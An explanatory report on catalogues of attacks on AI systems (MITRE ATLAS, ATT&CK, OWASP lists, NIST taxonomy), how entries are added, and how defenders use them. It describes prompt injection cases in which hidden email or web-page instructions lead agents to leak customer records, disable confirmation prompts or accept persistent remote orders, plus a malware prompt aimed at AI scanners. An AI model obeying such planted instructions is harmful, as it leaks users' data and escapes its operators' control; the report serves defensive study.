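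Copying ATT&CK was practical. Microsoft wanted security analysts to use the matrix without learning a new framework, and many already knew ATT&CK. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the security company McAfee, in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security work. Copying the format also meant existing software would need little change. MITRE adapted the ATLAS Navigator, a program for browsing and annotating the matrix, from its existing one for ATT&CK.

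The format also suited the attacks, since Microsoft had found that people who attack machine learning combine new methods with old ones such as phishing. An exercise by Microsoft's own red team shows why ATT&CK's list of tactics needed additions. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the team attacked an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud computing resources. They queried it until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATT&CK had no tactic for gaining access to a model or for preparing an attack on a copy, so the new catalogue has one for each.

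### How ATLAS grew

MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with its own website. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques, 13 case studies of particular attacks or exercises, and 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK. The catalogue grew slowly at first. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) adds two case studies and no techniques, and in some later years more than six months passed between updates.

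MITRE had counted 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025. Two months later the totals were 84 and 42, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes its figures from MITRE's list of changes. CyberDefenders puts the May 2026 release at about 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
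| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

The May figures probably still held in July, because MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a data file labelled as the July version, dates its last change to 27 May. EC-Council, a training company, counts 170 techniques, but this appears to include sub-techniques.

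ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and about 35 in the following eight months. One cause was the spread of AI agents, which give attackers more to target than a chatbot does. Attackers can tamper with an agent's memory or search its settings for passwords. In October 2025, MITRE added a tactic for moving from one system to another, noting in the description that agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

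The other cause was that more people were working on the catalogue. In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, started a project called Secure AI to strengthen ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit it with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies and at least ten mitigations. The project also made it easier for outsiders to submit proposals, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases so defenders would get updates sooner. The centre can also study a new product quickly, as it did with an open-source agent in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026).

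Many of the agent techniques came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity had already published its own AI Agents Attack Matrix and worked with MITRE to adapt parts of it. It lists 14 techniques and sub-techniques from this work, which match all but one of the 15 that MITRE added in September 2025. The rise in the count is poor evidence that attacks increased at the same rate, because some of these techniques were already in another catalogue and the total depends on how finely the editors divide them. For example, tampering with an agent's context (the information it works from) accounts for three of the 15, with one general entry, one for the agent's long-term memory and one for a single conversation.

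### The OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy

OWASP published its Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications in 2023. Like OWASP's existing Top 10 for web applications, which many programmers already knew, it was meant for people who build software. The list is short and ranked, with prompt injection first. Some entries are weaknesses rather than attack techniques. "Excessive agency", for example, means a developer has given a model more power than it needs. The developer can fix this before any attack, but a security analyst monitoring the live system may be unable to.

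A separate OWASP list for applications that use agents followed in December 2025. In June 2026 OWASP formed an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with the problems of people who run agents, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe*.

NIST published the first edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in January 2024 and the second in March 2025. It intends the taxonomy to give other standards and guides a common language. The taxonomy groups attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen, and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli had described attackers in much the same way. NIST deliberately keeps to the terms of the academic literature, so the taxonomy is closer to a textbook than to ATLAS.

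SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that NIST added a section on the security of agents to the second edition and expanded its list of indirect prompt injection methods. In one self-spreading attack, a model reads an email containing instructions to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list. The second edition also covers the theoretical limits on making AI robust and the lack of reliable tests for whether proposed defences work.

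In January 2026 NIST asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* covers indirect prompt injection, poisoned models, and models that do harm without any attacker, for instance by pursuing the wrong goal. On 9 November NIST released a draft third edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index of them. Hamin and colleagues (2026), who wrote the draft, come from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. The public can comment until 18 December.

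In its announcement, NIST (2026) refers to "Agentic SI Systems". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The new term does not mean that the draft is about machines smarter than people, as NIST still lists chatbots among its keywords.

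### What contributors gain

MITRE and NIST have public missions to explain their involvement, but most of the organisations that contribute to ATLAS are businesses. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors to the latest phase of Secure AI:

- **Banks:** Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered.
- **Security companies:** AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet.
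- **Technology, consulting and telecoms companies:** Microsoft, Fujitsu, Booz Allen Hamilton, Sopra Steria and Verizon Business.
- **Other industries:** Siemens and the hospital company HCA Healthcare.

Most of the contributors are companies that use or protect AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the leading models, are not on the list.

Banks hold data that thieves want. In Microsoft's 2020 interviews, one bank said it wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so. A bank that contributes to a catalogue can get the attacks that worry it included and share the cost of the research. It may also find it easier to satisfy regulators. Zenity argues that companies can use a recognised framework to show they have thought about the risks. Zenity benefits if companies believe this, but it is a plausible reason for a heavily regulated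 business to take part.

For security companies, the catalogue is partly a sales tool. Zenity tells customers that "framework alignment is becoming a procurement signal", meaning that buyers check whether a product's alerts match ATLAS techniques. A company that helped write the techniques can expect to do well in that check, and can describe itself as an authority on them.

Coverage claims need careful reading. Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, advertises direct coverage of 93% of tactics, or 13 of 14, in its *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026). The map dates from February 2026 but uses a version from October 2025 with 66 techniques. MITRE's release with 66 techniques had 15 tactics, and by November there were 16 tactics and 84 techniques. Gray Swan also states that it covers only six of 14 recent additions on agents, which a buyer who read only the headline figure would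 miss.

Microsoft's motives are more mixed, because it sells AI services, sells security products and has its own systems to defend. Some organisations in its 2020 interviews assumed that the supplier of an AI service would deal with attacks. These customers can learn from a public catalogue what they need to watch for themselves, which helps them but also shifts some of the responsibility away from suppliers. Microsoft does not give this as a reason for its involvement.

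Vendors could distort the catalogue even if every technique they submit is real. A company that sells protection for AI agents studies agents, so it will propose many narrowly defined techniques against them. Fewer contributors propose attacks that no product addresses, or that mainly harm people who don't buy security software. An analyst may then assume that the most crowded part of the matrix is the most dangerous.

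However, vendors often see new attacks early, and few other organisations would pay staff to write them up. The amount of evidence behind vendors' proposals also varies. For the first ATLAS update of 2026, Zenity contributed to a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that hid its communications in ordinary traffic to an OpenAI service, and this case inspired a new technique. The same update includes another technique, "AI Agent Clickbait", in which a web page lures an agent into a harmful action. Zenity explains it with an example that it labels hypothetical.

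None of this shows that any particular entry is wrong. MITRE decides what to publish, and the entries are open to everyone, including a vendor's competitors. In February 2026, MITRE also announced an independent advisory council to support the integrity and long-term future of ATT&CK, its older catalogue (MITRE, 2026).

### Why there are several catalogues

The hostile email to DeskHelp, the parcel company's invented assistant, fits entries in several catalogues. In ATLAS, it is prompt injection followed by "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which MITRE added in September 2025. It falls under prompt injection in OWASP's list and indirect prompt injection in the NIST taxonomy. It may also fit entries in ATT&CK, since MITRE added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents there in October 2026, as 三村 reported in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (2026).

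There are several catalogues partly because they are for different people. A programmer designing DeskHelp needs a short list of mistakes to avoid, while an analyst who monitors it needs to know what an attacker might do next. Someone writing a standard needs definitions that will not change every month. A single document covering all these needs would probably be too long for the programmer and too vague for the analyst. CyberDefenders recommends using ATLAS for techniques and real cases, and NIST and OWASP for vocabulary and for explaining risk.

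Separate catalogues can also fill each other's gaps. ATLAS is about adversaries, so it has little on accidental failures, which Microsoft and Harvard included in their 2019 table. ATLAS is updated monthly, so it can cover new products quickly, whereas more than a year passed between NIST's first two editions. A public body that consults widely is also a useful check if vendors have too much influence over a faster list.

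Kumar, Nyström and colleagues wanted a single place where analysts could see every kind of attack, but there are now several catalogues. A company that uses more than one has to work out which entries correspond and keep up as the names change. In 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and NIST renamed its "abuse" class of attacks "misuse" and widened it to include jailbreaks. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) warns that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Teams that each use a different catalogue could easily have the same problem.

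The complaint is strongest where catalogues have the same readers and the same format. OWASP and NIST do different enough work to justify separate publications. It is harder to see why an analyst should have to look up prompt injection in both ATT&CK and ATLAS, since MITRE maintains both and designed ATLAS so that people who knew ATT&CK would have nothing new to learn. MITRE reduces the work by recording the matching ATT&CK identifier for many ATLAS entries. But the two catalogues will probably overlap more as more companies put agents on their ordinary networks.

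## How does an attack get into a catalogue, and what do defenders do with it?

The ATLAS website shows the catalogue as a grid, with tactics across the top and techniques underneath. MITRE also publishes the whole catalogue as a data file that programs can read. The file has four kinds of entry: tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations (defences). It also records links between them, such as which techniques the attackers used in each case study.

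### What one entry contains

The first technique in the file is a simple one, in which attackers read published research to find out what AI a company uses. The July 2026 version from MITRE gives these details:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0000 |
| Name | Search Open Technical Databases |
| Kind of system | Enterprise (other entries apply to predictive, generative or agentic AI) |
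| Matching ATT&CK technique | T1596 |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| Created | 13 May 2021 |
| Last changed | 27 May 2026 |

The technique also has a written description and three sub-techniques: searching journals, preprint archives (where researchers post papers before peer review) and technical blogs. Each sub-technique has its own identifier and maturity grade.

MITRE introduced the maturity grades in September 2025 to show how much evidence there is that a technique works:

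- Feasible: researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

These grades don't measure danger or difficulty. MITRE grades searching preprint archives as "demonstrated" but searching journals as only "feasible", although a journal article is no harder for an attacker to read. The likely reason is that a team in one ATLAS case study found its target in a preprint.

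"Realized" also doesn't indicate how often attackers use a technique, since the definition requires only one incident. The attack doesn't have to succeed, either. One case study describes Skynet, malware containing a prompt injection meant to make AI-based scanners classify the file as harmless. The injection failed on every model that the security company Check Point tested.

Each case study is either an "incident", meaning a real attack, or an "exercise". In one incident, a man wore wigs to match the photographs on forged driving licences. He fooled an automated identity check and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits from California.

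A case study breaks the attack into steps and labels each with a technique and the tactic it served. The same technique can appear under different tactics because attackers use it for different purposes. For example, researchers fooled a malware detector to avoid detection, while criminals fooled a face-recognition system to get into a tax service.

### From a report to a published entry

ATLAS draws on real attacks, red-team demonstrations and what MITRE calls "the state of the possible from academic research". Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations, case studies or corrections. To submit a case study, they upload a file, and the website automatically checks its format, according to the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*.

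This check can catch a missing date but not a false claim. MITRE's staff still have to judge the evidence and decide whether an existing technique covers the attack. Once an entry is in MITRE's source files, a script combines those files into the published data file, which the website loads.

MITRE credits the one case study it added in September 2025 to a user's submission. The case concerns a commercial system that looked for phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In the system's logs, researchers found pages on which attackers had altered companies' logos by hand. The altered logos fooled the part of the system that compared a page's appearance with the real site, but other parts still flagged the pages. The case dates from December 2022, so it took almost three years to reach the catalogue.

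A more recent case reached the catalogue much faster. On 29 April 2026 Microsoft privately reported a flaw in a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude work automatically on code stored on GitHub. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, Microsoft published its findings a month later, and MITRE added a case study on 31 July. The case study is number 67 in a sequence that starts at zero, so ATLAS had grown well beyond the 57 case studies counted in May. The file's header still misleadingly gives 27 May as the date of its last change.

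An attack can enter ATLAS even when suppliers do not accept that it exploits a vulnerability. The security company Lumia showed that someone with access to a user's computer could take login tokens from the memory of the Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT desktop applications and read the user's conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as "informational", and Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary that would merit a CVE. ATLAS still includes the case. The suppliers had a point, because an intruder who already controls a computer can do a great deal of harm anyway, but a defender may still want to know that chat histories are at risk.

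### Different rules for different catalogues

ATT&CK has a much stricter entry rule. MITRE's *Contribute* excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have used. Contributors must supply evidence that real attackers used the technique, name the closest existing entries and explain how the technique differs from them. MITRE updates ATT&CK about every six months and warns that many contributions will only strengthen an existing entry.

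The stricter rule makes ATT&CK a better guide to what attackers do, but slower to add new techniques. In March 2023, ATLAS had a case study in which a researcher used prompt injection to run code on the server of MathGPT, a website that answered mathematics questions. ATT&CK did not list prompt injection until October 2026. A company that relied only on ATT&CK would have been warned three and a half years later, though it would also have spent no time on techniques that only researchers use.

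The NIST taxonomy instead catalogues classes of attack. The draft by Hamin and colleagues sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's aims and means. Because the taxonomy follows the research literature, it can include attacks that no criminal has tried. OWASP's contributors rely largely on expert judgement to choose and rank the most serious risks to applications.

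DeskHelp, the parcel company's invented assistant, has a close relative in ATLAS. Researchers from Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one at McKinsey, a consulting firm. It read customers' emails, looked up their history and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. The researchers sent emails that made the agent reveal what tools and data it had, and then wrote one that made it retrieve private customer records and email them out. The catalogues would describe the attack on DeskHelp in different ways:

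| Catalogue | Where DeskHelp fits | What the catalogue leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by theft of data through the agent's own tools | How often attackers do this and how much it costs their victims |
| NIST taxonomy | An attack on a generative model already in use, by someone who wants private data, controls some of the text it reads and needs no knowledge of its weights | The order of the steps and the traces they leave |
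| OWASP list | Prompt injection, made worse by excessive agency | The evidence from particular attacks, and whether the ranking suits this company |

Defenders can use the NIST description to judge whether keeping the model secret would protect the spreadsheet. It will not if the attacker needs no knowledge of the weights. OWASP's "excessive agency" entry leads most directly to a repair, while ATLAS would be more helpful to an analyst investigating the theft. The parcel company cannot use any of the three to check whether its own version of DeskHelp is vulnerable. It would need a CVE record for that.

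### ShadowRay, a real attack in the catalogues

Ray is free software that spreads AI work across a group of computers, called a cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. In late 2023 security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray, and Anyscale promptly fixed four. The fifth was that Ray's job service had no login, so anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it.

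Anyscale did not consider this a vulnerability. Ray is meant to run code that people send it, and its documentation tells users to keep clusters on a protected network. The CVE Program marked the record as disputed, which does not indicate who is right. The record in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* consists of one sentence describing what an attacker can do and one giving Anyscale's objection.

Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* then reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters. Oligo, which sells security software, found a remote-control connection dating from 5 September 2023, before the flaw was public. The attackers had mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, which ran on the victims' expensive processors. They had also stolen scrambled passwords, and the clusters held access keys for cloud services, databases, payment accounts and AI services.

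Many security scanners ignore disputed CVEs, and Google's database of flaws in open-source software did not include this one. Anyscale's position was reasonable for companies that followed Anyscale's instructions. But Oligo found that Ray's official setup guides encouraged users to open its control page to every network connection. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job service.

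MITRE added the ATLAS case study in March 2025. Some of its seven steps describe what Oligo saw, and others describe what the attackers could have done.

| Step | Tactic | Specific to AI? | What Oligo saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the internet for exposed clusters | Reconnaissance | No | Exposed clusters that attackers had already found |
| Run code through the job service | Initial access | No, though the software is for AI | Attackers' jobs in the clusters' histories |
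| Collect models and training data | Collection | Yes | AI work running on machines the attackers controlled |
| Collect passwords and access keys | Credential access | Mostly no | Theft of scrambled passwords, and many exposed keys |
| Send data out | Exfiltration | No, though the data may include models | Remote-control connections that could carry it |
| Replace the victim's models with malicious ones | Initial access | Yes | Keys that would have allowed it |
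| Cause financial loss | Impact | No | Cryptocurrency mining on the victims' machines |

Only two of the steps are specific to AI, and Oligo described both as possibilities. So ShadowRay is good evidence that attackers break into computers that run AI, but weak evidence that they steal or tamper with models. MITRE's case study also puts the value of the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion, whereas Oligo, its source, gave that figure for machines that "might have been compromised".

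MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) is the ATT&CK entry for the same attacks and lists ten techniques. It covers some ordinary steps that the ATLAS case study leaves out, such as gaining full control of a machine and disguising code to avoid detection, but it doesn't cover replacing models. An analyst investigating a hijacked cluster would want the ATT&CK entry to look for traces of the intruder and the ATLAS case study for a list of AI assets to check.

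Both entries add to the CVE record by describing what attackers did after they got in and what else they could have reached. They also avoid the dispute, since an attack technique can be real whether or not the supplier made a mistake. But the entries came late, ATT&CK's in December 2024 and ATLAS's in March 2025, at least eight months after the last activity that ATT&CK records. Anyone who needed to act quickly would have depended on Oligo's report, which already recommended the main defences. According to TechTarget, Oligo advised keeping clusters off the public internet, limiting access with firewalls, and adding a login.

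### Threat modelling

A catalogue entry prevents an attack only if someone reads it, recognises that it applies to their system and changes something. The change then has to stop the attack, and the attacker must not have an equally easy alternative. Defenders use catalogues in four main ways, all of which depend on these conditions.

Threat modelling usually comes first, ideally before the system is in use. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of good practice: what is the team building, how could it fail, how will the team respond, and was that response good enough? ATLAS helps with the second. DeskHelp's designers could write down that it reads strangers' emails, opens a shared folder and sends files, then go through the agent techniques in ATLAS to see which ones these abilities make possible. If they noticed the danger to the refund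 spreadsheet, they could give DeskHelp access to less of the folder before any customer used the system.

The process can fail at the first question. A company that did not know Ray had a job service could not have asked who might misuse that service, however carefully it read the catalogue. Designers may also treat the catalogue as complete and overlook an attack that nobody has listed. A threat model is only a document, so its findings go unaddressed if the team puts the launch date first.

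Infosecurity Magazine says a taxonomy is not enough by itself and recommends a separate framework for each of the other questions. This is sensible advice, though the article gives no evidence that companies using all four suffer fewer attacks. The article also argues that prompt injection probably has no complete fix, because it exploits the same ability to follow natural language that makes the product useful. If so, the designers can only give a probability as an answer to the last question.

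### Planning red-team tests

A red team can use the catalogue to choose techniques that suit the system. It attempts them, reports what worked and tests again after the repair. When time is short, the team can use the maturity grades to start with techniques that real attackers have used. It should also consider techniques graded only "feasible", because one of these may take little effort and suit the system well.

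MITRE has begun to turn catalogue entries into ready-made tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI. One of the first scenarios is prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The playbooks use Ansible, a tool for setting up computers automatically, so testers can repeat a test with a different model. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and to add the tests to Caldera, its program for imitating attackers automatically. This should help companies that cannot afford their own AI specialists.

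However, a passed test can be misleading because models do not behave the same way every time. Suppose a hostile email works on DeskHelp once in 20 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a team that stopped there would probably miss the flaw. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, and a real attacker can send thousands of emails.

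Suppliers may also be tempted to block only the exact wording used in a public test. After Zenity's exercise, Microsoft made a fix that stopped the researchers' prompts from working, but according to the ATLAS case study, other prompts might still work. Limiting what the agent can send is a better sign of progress than filtering out emails used in an earlier test. Testing also prevents attacks only if the product team has time to fix what the red team finds.

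### Mapping detections

Security teams also use catalogues to see which attacks they would notice. They label each detection rule with the technique it is meant to catch, then colour in those techniques on the matrix to find the gaps. A rule reduces harm only if the system records the right events, the rule detects the attack in them, and someone responds before the attacker has finished. ATLAS recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs, decisions and use of tools. Without such a log, the only evidence of an attack that DeskHelp's operator has might be an ordinary-looking reply to a customer.

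The label can hide how little a rule catches. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of scheduling a task on a Windows computer, which an intruder can do through several programs or by editing the system's settings directly. A rule may detect only one of these methods. Feffer's team at MITRE calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an "implementation". If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's coverage of that technique is 2 out of 8, but the ordinary chart would still show its box in green.

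Feffer also grades a rule by how hard it is to evade and how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity. A DeskHelp rule that looked for white text would be easy to evade, because the attacker could hide the instruction some other way. An alarm whenever the assistant attached a file would be hard to evade but would go off constantly during normal use. A rule that looked for files from another customer's case would do better on both counts. MITRE's new tools calculate these scores for conventional Windows attacks, and defenders of AI systems would need a similar list of implementations for ATLAS.

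Evidence from conventional security suggests that the problem is common. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules that three commercial products used in October 2022 to detect attacks on company computers. The products covered 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, but only 25% to 26% once the researchers removed rules for low and medium risks, which busy analysts often leave until later.

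No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Some happen outside what the products monitor, such as on social media, and others look too much like normal work. Virkud and colleagues also compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as named malware, and found that suppliers often labelled the same threat with different techniques. Comparing two companies' charts therefore may not show whether they have the same protection. The rules are four years old, so the percentages have probably changed, but labelling is still difficult.

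### Choosing controls

ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations, and each mitigation entry describes a defence and the stages of a system's life when it should be applied. The most relevant mitigation for DeskHelp is to limit an agent's use of tools once it has read untrusted text. Others are to give an agent only the permissions it needs, ask a person to approve important actions, and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

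The entries list defences but not how well they work. A company choosing between a filter and stricter permissions can learn from ATLAS that both exist, but not which would stop more attacks for the same money. Stricter permissions look like the better choice for DeskHelp, because an assistant that cannot open the refund spreadsheet cannot send it, however an email is worded, whereas a filter has to recognise every hostile email. Permissions would not stop an email from making DeskHelp give a customer false information, so the company might still want the filter.

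Defences can also be impractical. Every email DeskHelp reads comes from outside, so a strict limit on tools would apply all the time and could remove much of the reason for having an assistant. Human approval can become ineffective, because someone who approves hundreds of harmless attachments a day will soon stop looking at them. MITRE recognises the burden and suggests matching the amount of approval to the possible harm, but the company has to work out that harm for itself.

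Anyscale's documentation told Ray users from the beginning to isolate their clusters, which was the right control. GitLab's advisory on the flaw now links to the ATLAS case study and to Ray's instructions for requiring an access token. Yet in early November 2025, about eight months after the case study appeared, Oligo's researchers discovered a new worldwide campaign that used the same flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) that the attackers had turned clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The report cannot show how many attacks the catalogue prevented, because companies that had read the entry and closed off their clusters would not appear in it. It does show that many owners of exposed clusters had either not heard the advice or not followed it.

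## Do the catalogues list attacks before attackers use them?

ATLAS listed ShadowRay too late to help the first victims, but attackers hardly needed a research paper to think of such a simple attack. A catalogue is more likely to list an attack early if researchers invented it, as with adversarial examples, because the research is public before criminals use it.

### What the maturity grades show

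In its July 2026 data file for ATLAS, MITRE (2026) grades 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques by the evidence behind them: feasible (research), demonstrated (a realistic exercise) or realized (a real attack). Counting the grades gives a rough idea of how much of ATLAS covers attacks that attackers have not yet used. Some entries belong in more than one row of this table.

| Entries | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Share realized |
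|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 178 | 18 | 92 | 68 | 38% |
| The 59 oldest, dated May 2021 | 9 | 23 | 27 | 46% |
| The 33 dated 2026 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 30% |
| The 27 that apply only to AI agents | 3 | 16 | 8 | 30% |
| The 49 that apply only to ordinary company systems | 4 | 23 | 22 | 45% |

MITRE has recorded no real attack for 110 of the 178 ATLAS entries (62%), including 32 of the oldest, which have been in the file for more than five years. So ATLAS lists many techniques before anyone is known to have used them. Whether this counts as foresight depends on how many of these techniques attackers eventually use. Judging by the oldest entries, many probably go unused for a long time.

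The true share of techniques that attackers have used is probably higher than 38%, because a grade reflects only the attacks MITRE knows about. Victims often don't report attacks or never notice them. For example, someone who copies a model by sending it ordinary questions may look like any other customer.

MITRE is also sometimes slow to raise a grade. In April 2026 it added an entry for phishing with deepfakes, which are fake recordings or videos of real people. MITRE grades the technique as only feasible, but the entry links to ten cases in the AI Incident Database, including a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It grades indirect prompt injection as only demonstrated, although the Skynet malware, which contains a hidden message to AI scanners, looks like a real attempt at it.

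MITRE's grades don't show whether the listing or the attack came first. For most of the ten entries from 2026 that MITRE already grades as realized, the attack probably came first. The creation dates aren't always reliable either, because MITRE sometimes reorganises its entries. Thoughtworks lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" among the additions of February 2026, but the equivalent entry in the July file has a creation date of 31 July.

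Many of the realized entries also required no foresight, because they describe things criminals did long before ATLAS existed, such as buying ordinary computers, opening accounts and using stolen passwords. The realized share is lower among the entries that apply only to AI agents, where a warning would be most useful.

### Three attacks, from research to real use

Another approach is to compare when researchers described each attack, when MITRE listed it and when somebody first used it to cause trouble. The dates of first use are the least certain, because they are only the dates of the earliest well-known cases.

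| Attack | First public research | First ATLAS entry | First known hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 2006 or earlier | May 2021 | March 2016 |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | October 2023 | September 2022 for pranks, June 2025 for malware |
| Abuse of an AI agent's tools | February 2023 | October 2023 | July 2025 |

Data poisoning is the clearest case of an attack that was used before a catalogue listed it. Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks on training from other attacks in 2006. Ten years later, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to teach it abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Defenders had research on such attacks by then, but ATLAS did not exist yet. Microsoft employed plenty of people who could have understood that research, which supports the argument for having catalogues,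 though it doesn't prove that a list would have changed Microsoft's plans.

Whether ATLAS listed prompt injection before attackers used it depends on what counts as an attack. In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed publicly that a language model would ignore its instructions if a user's text told it to. Within days, Twitter users were using the trick to make a company's automated account post absurd claims. If these pranks count as attacks, ATLAS was 13 months late. If only criminal use counts, it was 20 months ahead of the Skynet malware, which appeared in June 2025 and whose prompt injection failed.

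ATT&CK had no entry for prompt injection until October 2026, but MITRE had already mentioned the attack in an ATT&CK entry on another subject. That entry, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense with sources retrieved in April 2026, notes that some attackers may use invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails or documents.

Whether MITRE listed the abuse of agents' tools before attackers tried it depends on how specific an entry has to be. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that text on a web page could take control of a model connected to other software. MITRE added an entry for the general technique that October. In July 2025, someone slipped instructions into Amazon's coding assistant telling it to delete users' files, though Amazon said a mistake in the code stopped them from running. That entry was 21 months old by then, but MITRE didn't add one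 for destroying data through an agent's tools until four months after the attempt.

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a malicious connector that agents could use to send email through a service called Postmark. The connector sent each message as requested but also secretly copied it to the attacker. MITRE dates its entry on sending data out through an agent's tools to 30 September, within days of Koi's report, and its entry on poisoned tools to March 2026. The general entry from 2023 would not have helped much, because it describes an attacker who gets the model to misuse a tool. Here the model used the tool correctly, and the tool's own code stole the email.

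MITRE therefore published its broad entries for prompt injection and tool abuse before serious attacks occurred, but usually added its narrower ones afterwards. A broad entry is enough for a designer deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, but an administrator deciding which connector to remove this week needs another source.

### Ten days of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that acts on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. People can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that other users share. It became popular quickly at the start of 2026, and security researchers soon found ways to attack it. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense investigated four of their reports from a ten-day period.

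| Date | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet. A researcher could read passwords for connected services and take full control of the container, the sealed-off environment in which the agent ran. |
| 26 January | A skill with a hidden malicious prompt could run code on a user's machine. Flaws in the site for sharing skills helped make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. |
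| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could turn off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation, break out of its container and run commands on the computer itself. |
| 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page could imitate OpenClaw's internal control markers and plant lasting orders, so an attacker could go on directing the agent from a distance. |

The Center published its findings on 9 February, six days after the last report. This was extremely fast by ATLAS's standards. The Center said it had discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". It also found that all the techniques involved were fairly mature, having already been demonstrated or realized elsewhere.

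The July data file helps to explain how a technique can be unique to one product and also established elsewhere. Six entries in the file have a creation date of 30 January 2026, and they are probably six of the seven. Four of them have a matching technique in ATT&CK: getting someone to click a malicious link, breaking out of a container, and exploiting a software flaw either to steal passwords or to get past defences. These four were new to ATLAS, but intruders had been using them on ordinary computers for years. The other two, running a poisoned tool and using the victim's own agent as a remote control, are more specific to AI.

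The catalogue arguably lagged behind the product. People were already running OpenClaw when MITRE added the techniques, and anyone who looked in ATLAS for advice about it in January would have found nothing specific. Criminals were interested too, since MITRE now cites a report of malicious skills that stole users' cryptocurrency. The Center listed no defence for three of the techniques in its February table, including breaking out of the container, and wrote that the matter was still under investigation.

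The other reading is that ATLAS already listed the important methods. The Center names prompt injection, the misuse of an agent's tools and changes to an agent's configuration as common techniques in the four cases. ATLAS had entries for all three by the end of September 2025, four months before the first report. So OpenClaw's developers could have learned from ATLAS that their agent might follow instructions in a web page, and that an attacker who controlled the agent might switch off its safety settings.

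The second reading is more convincing as a judgement of ATLAS, which is supposed to describe methods, not products. But it does little to help OpenClaw's users, who could not redesign the agent and needed to know which version was safe. The CVE record gave them that information for the one-click attack. Administrators did not need a catalogue of AI attacks to deal with the exposed control pages, because the obvious remedy was to take them off the internet.

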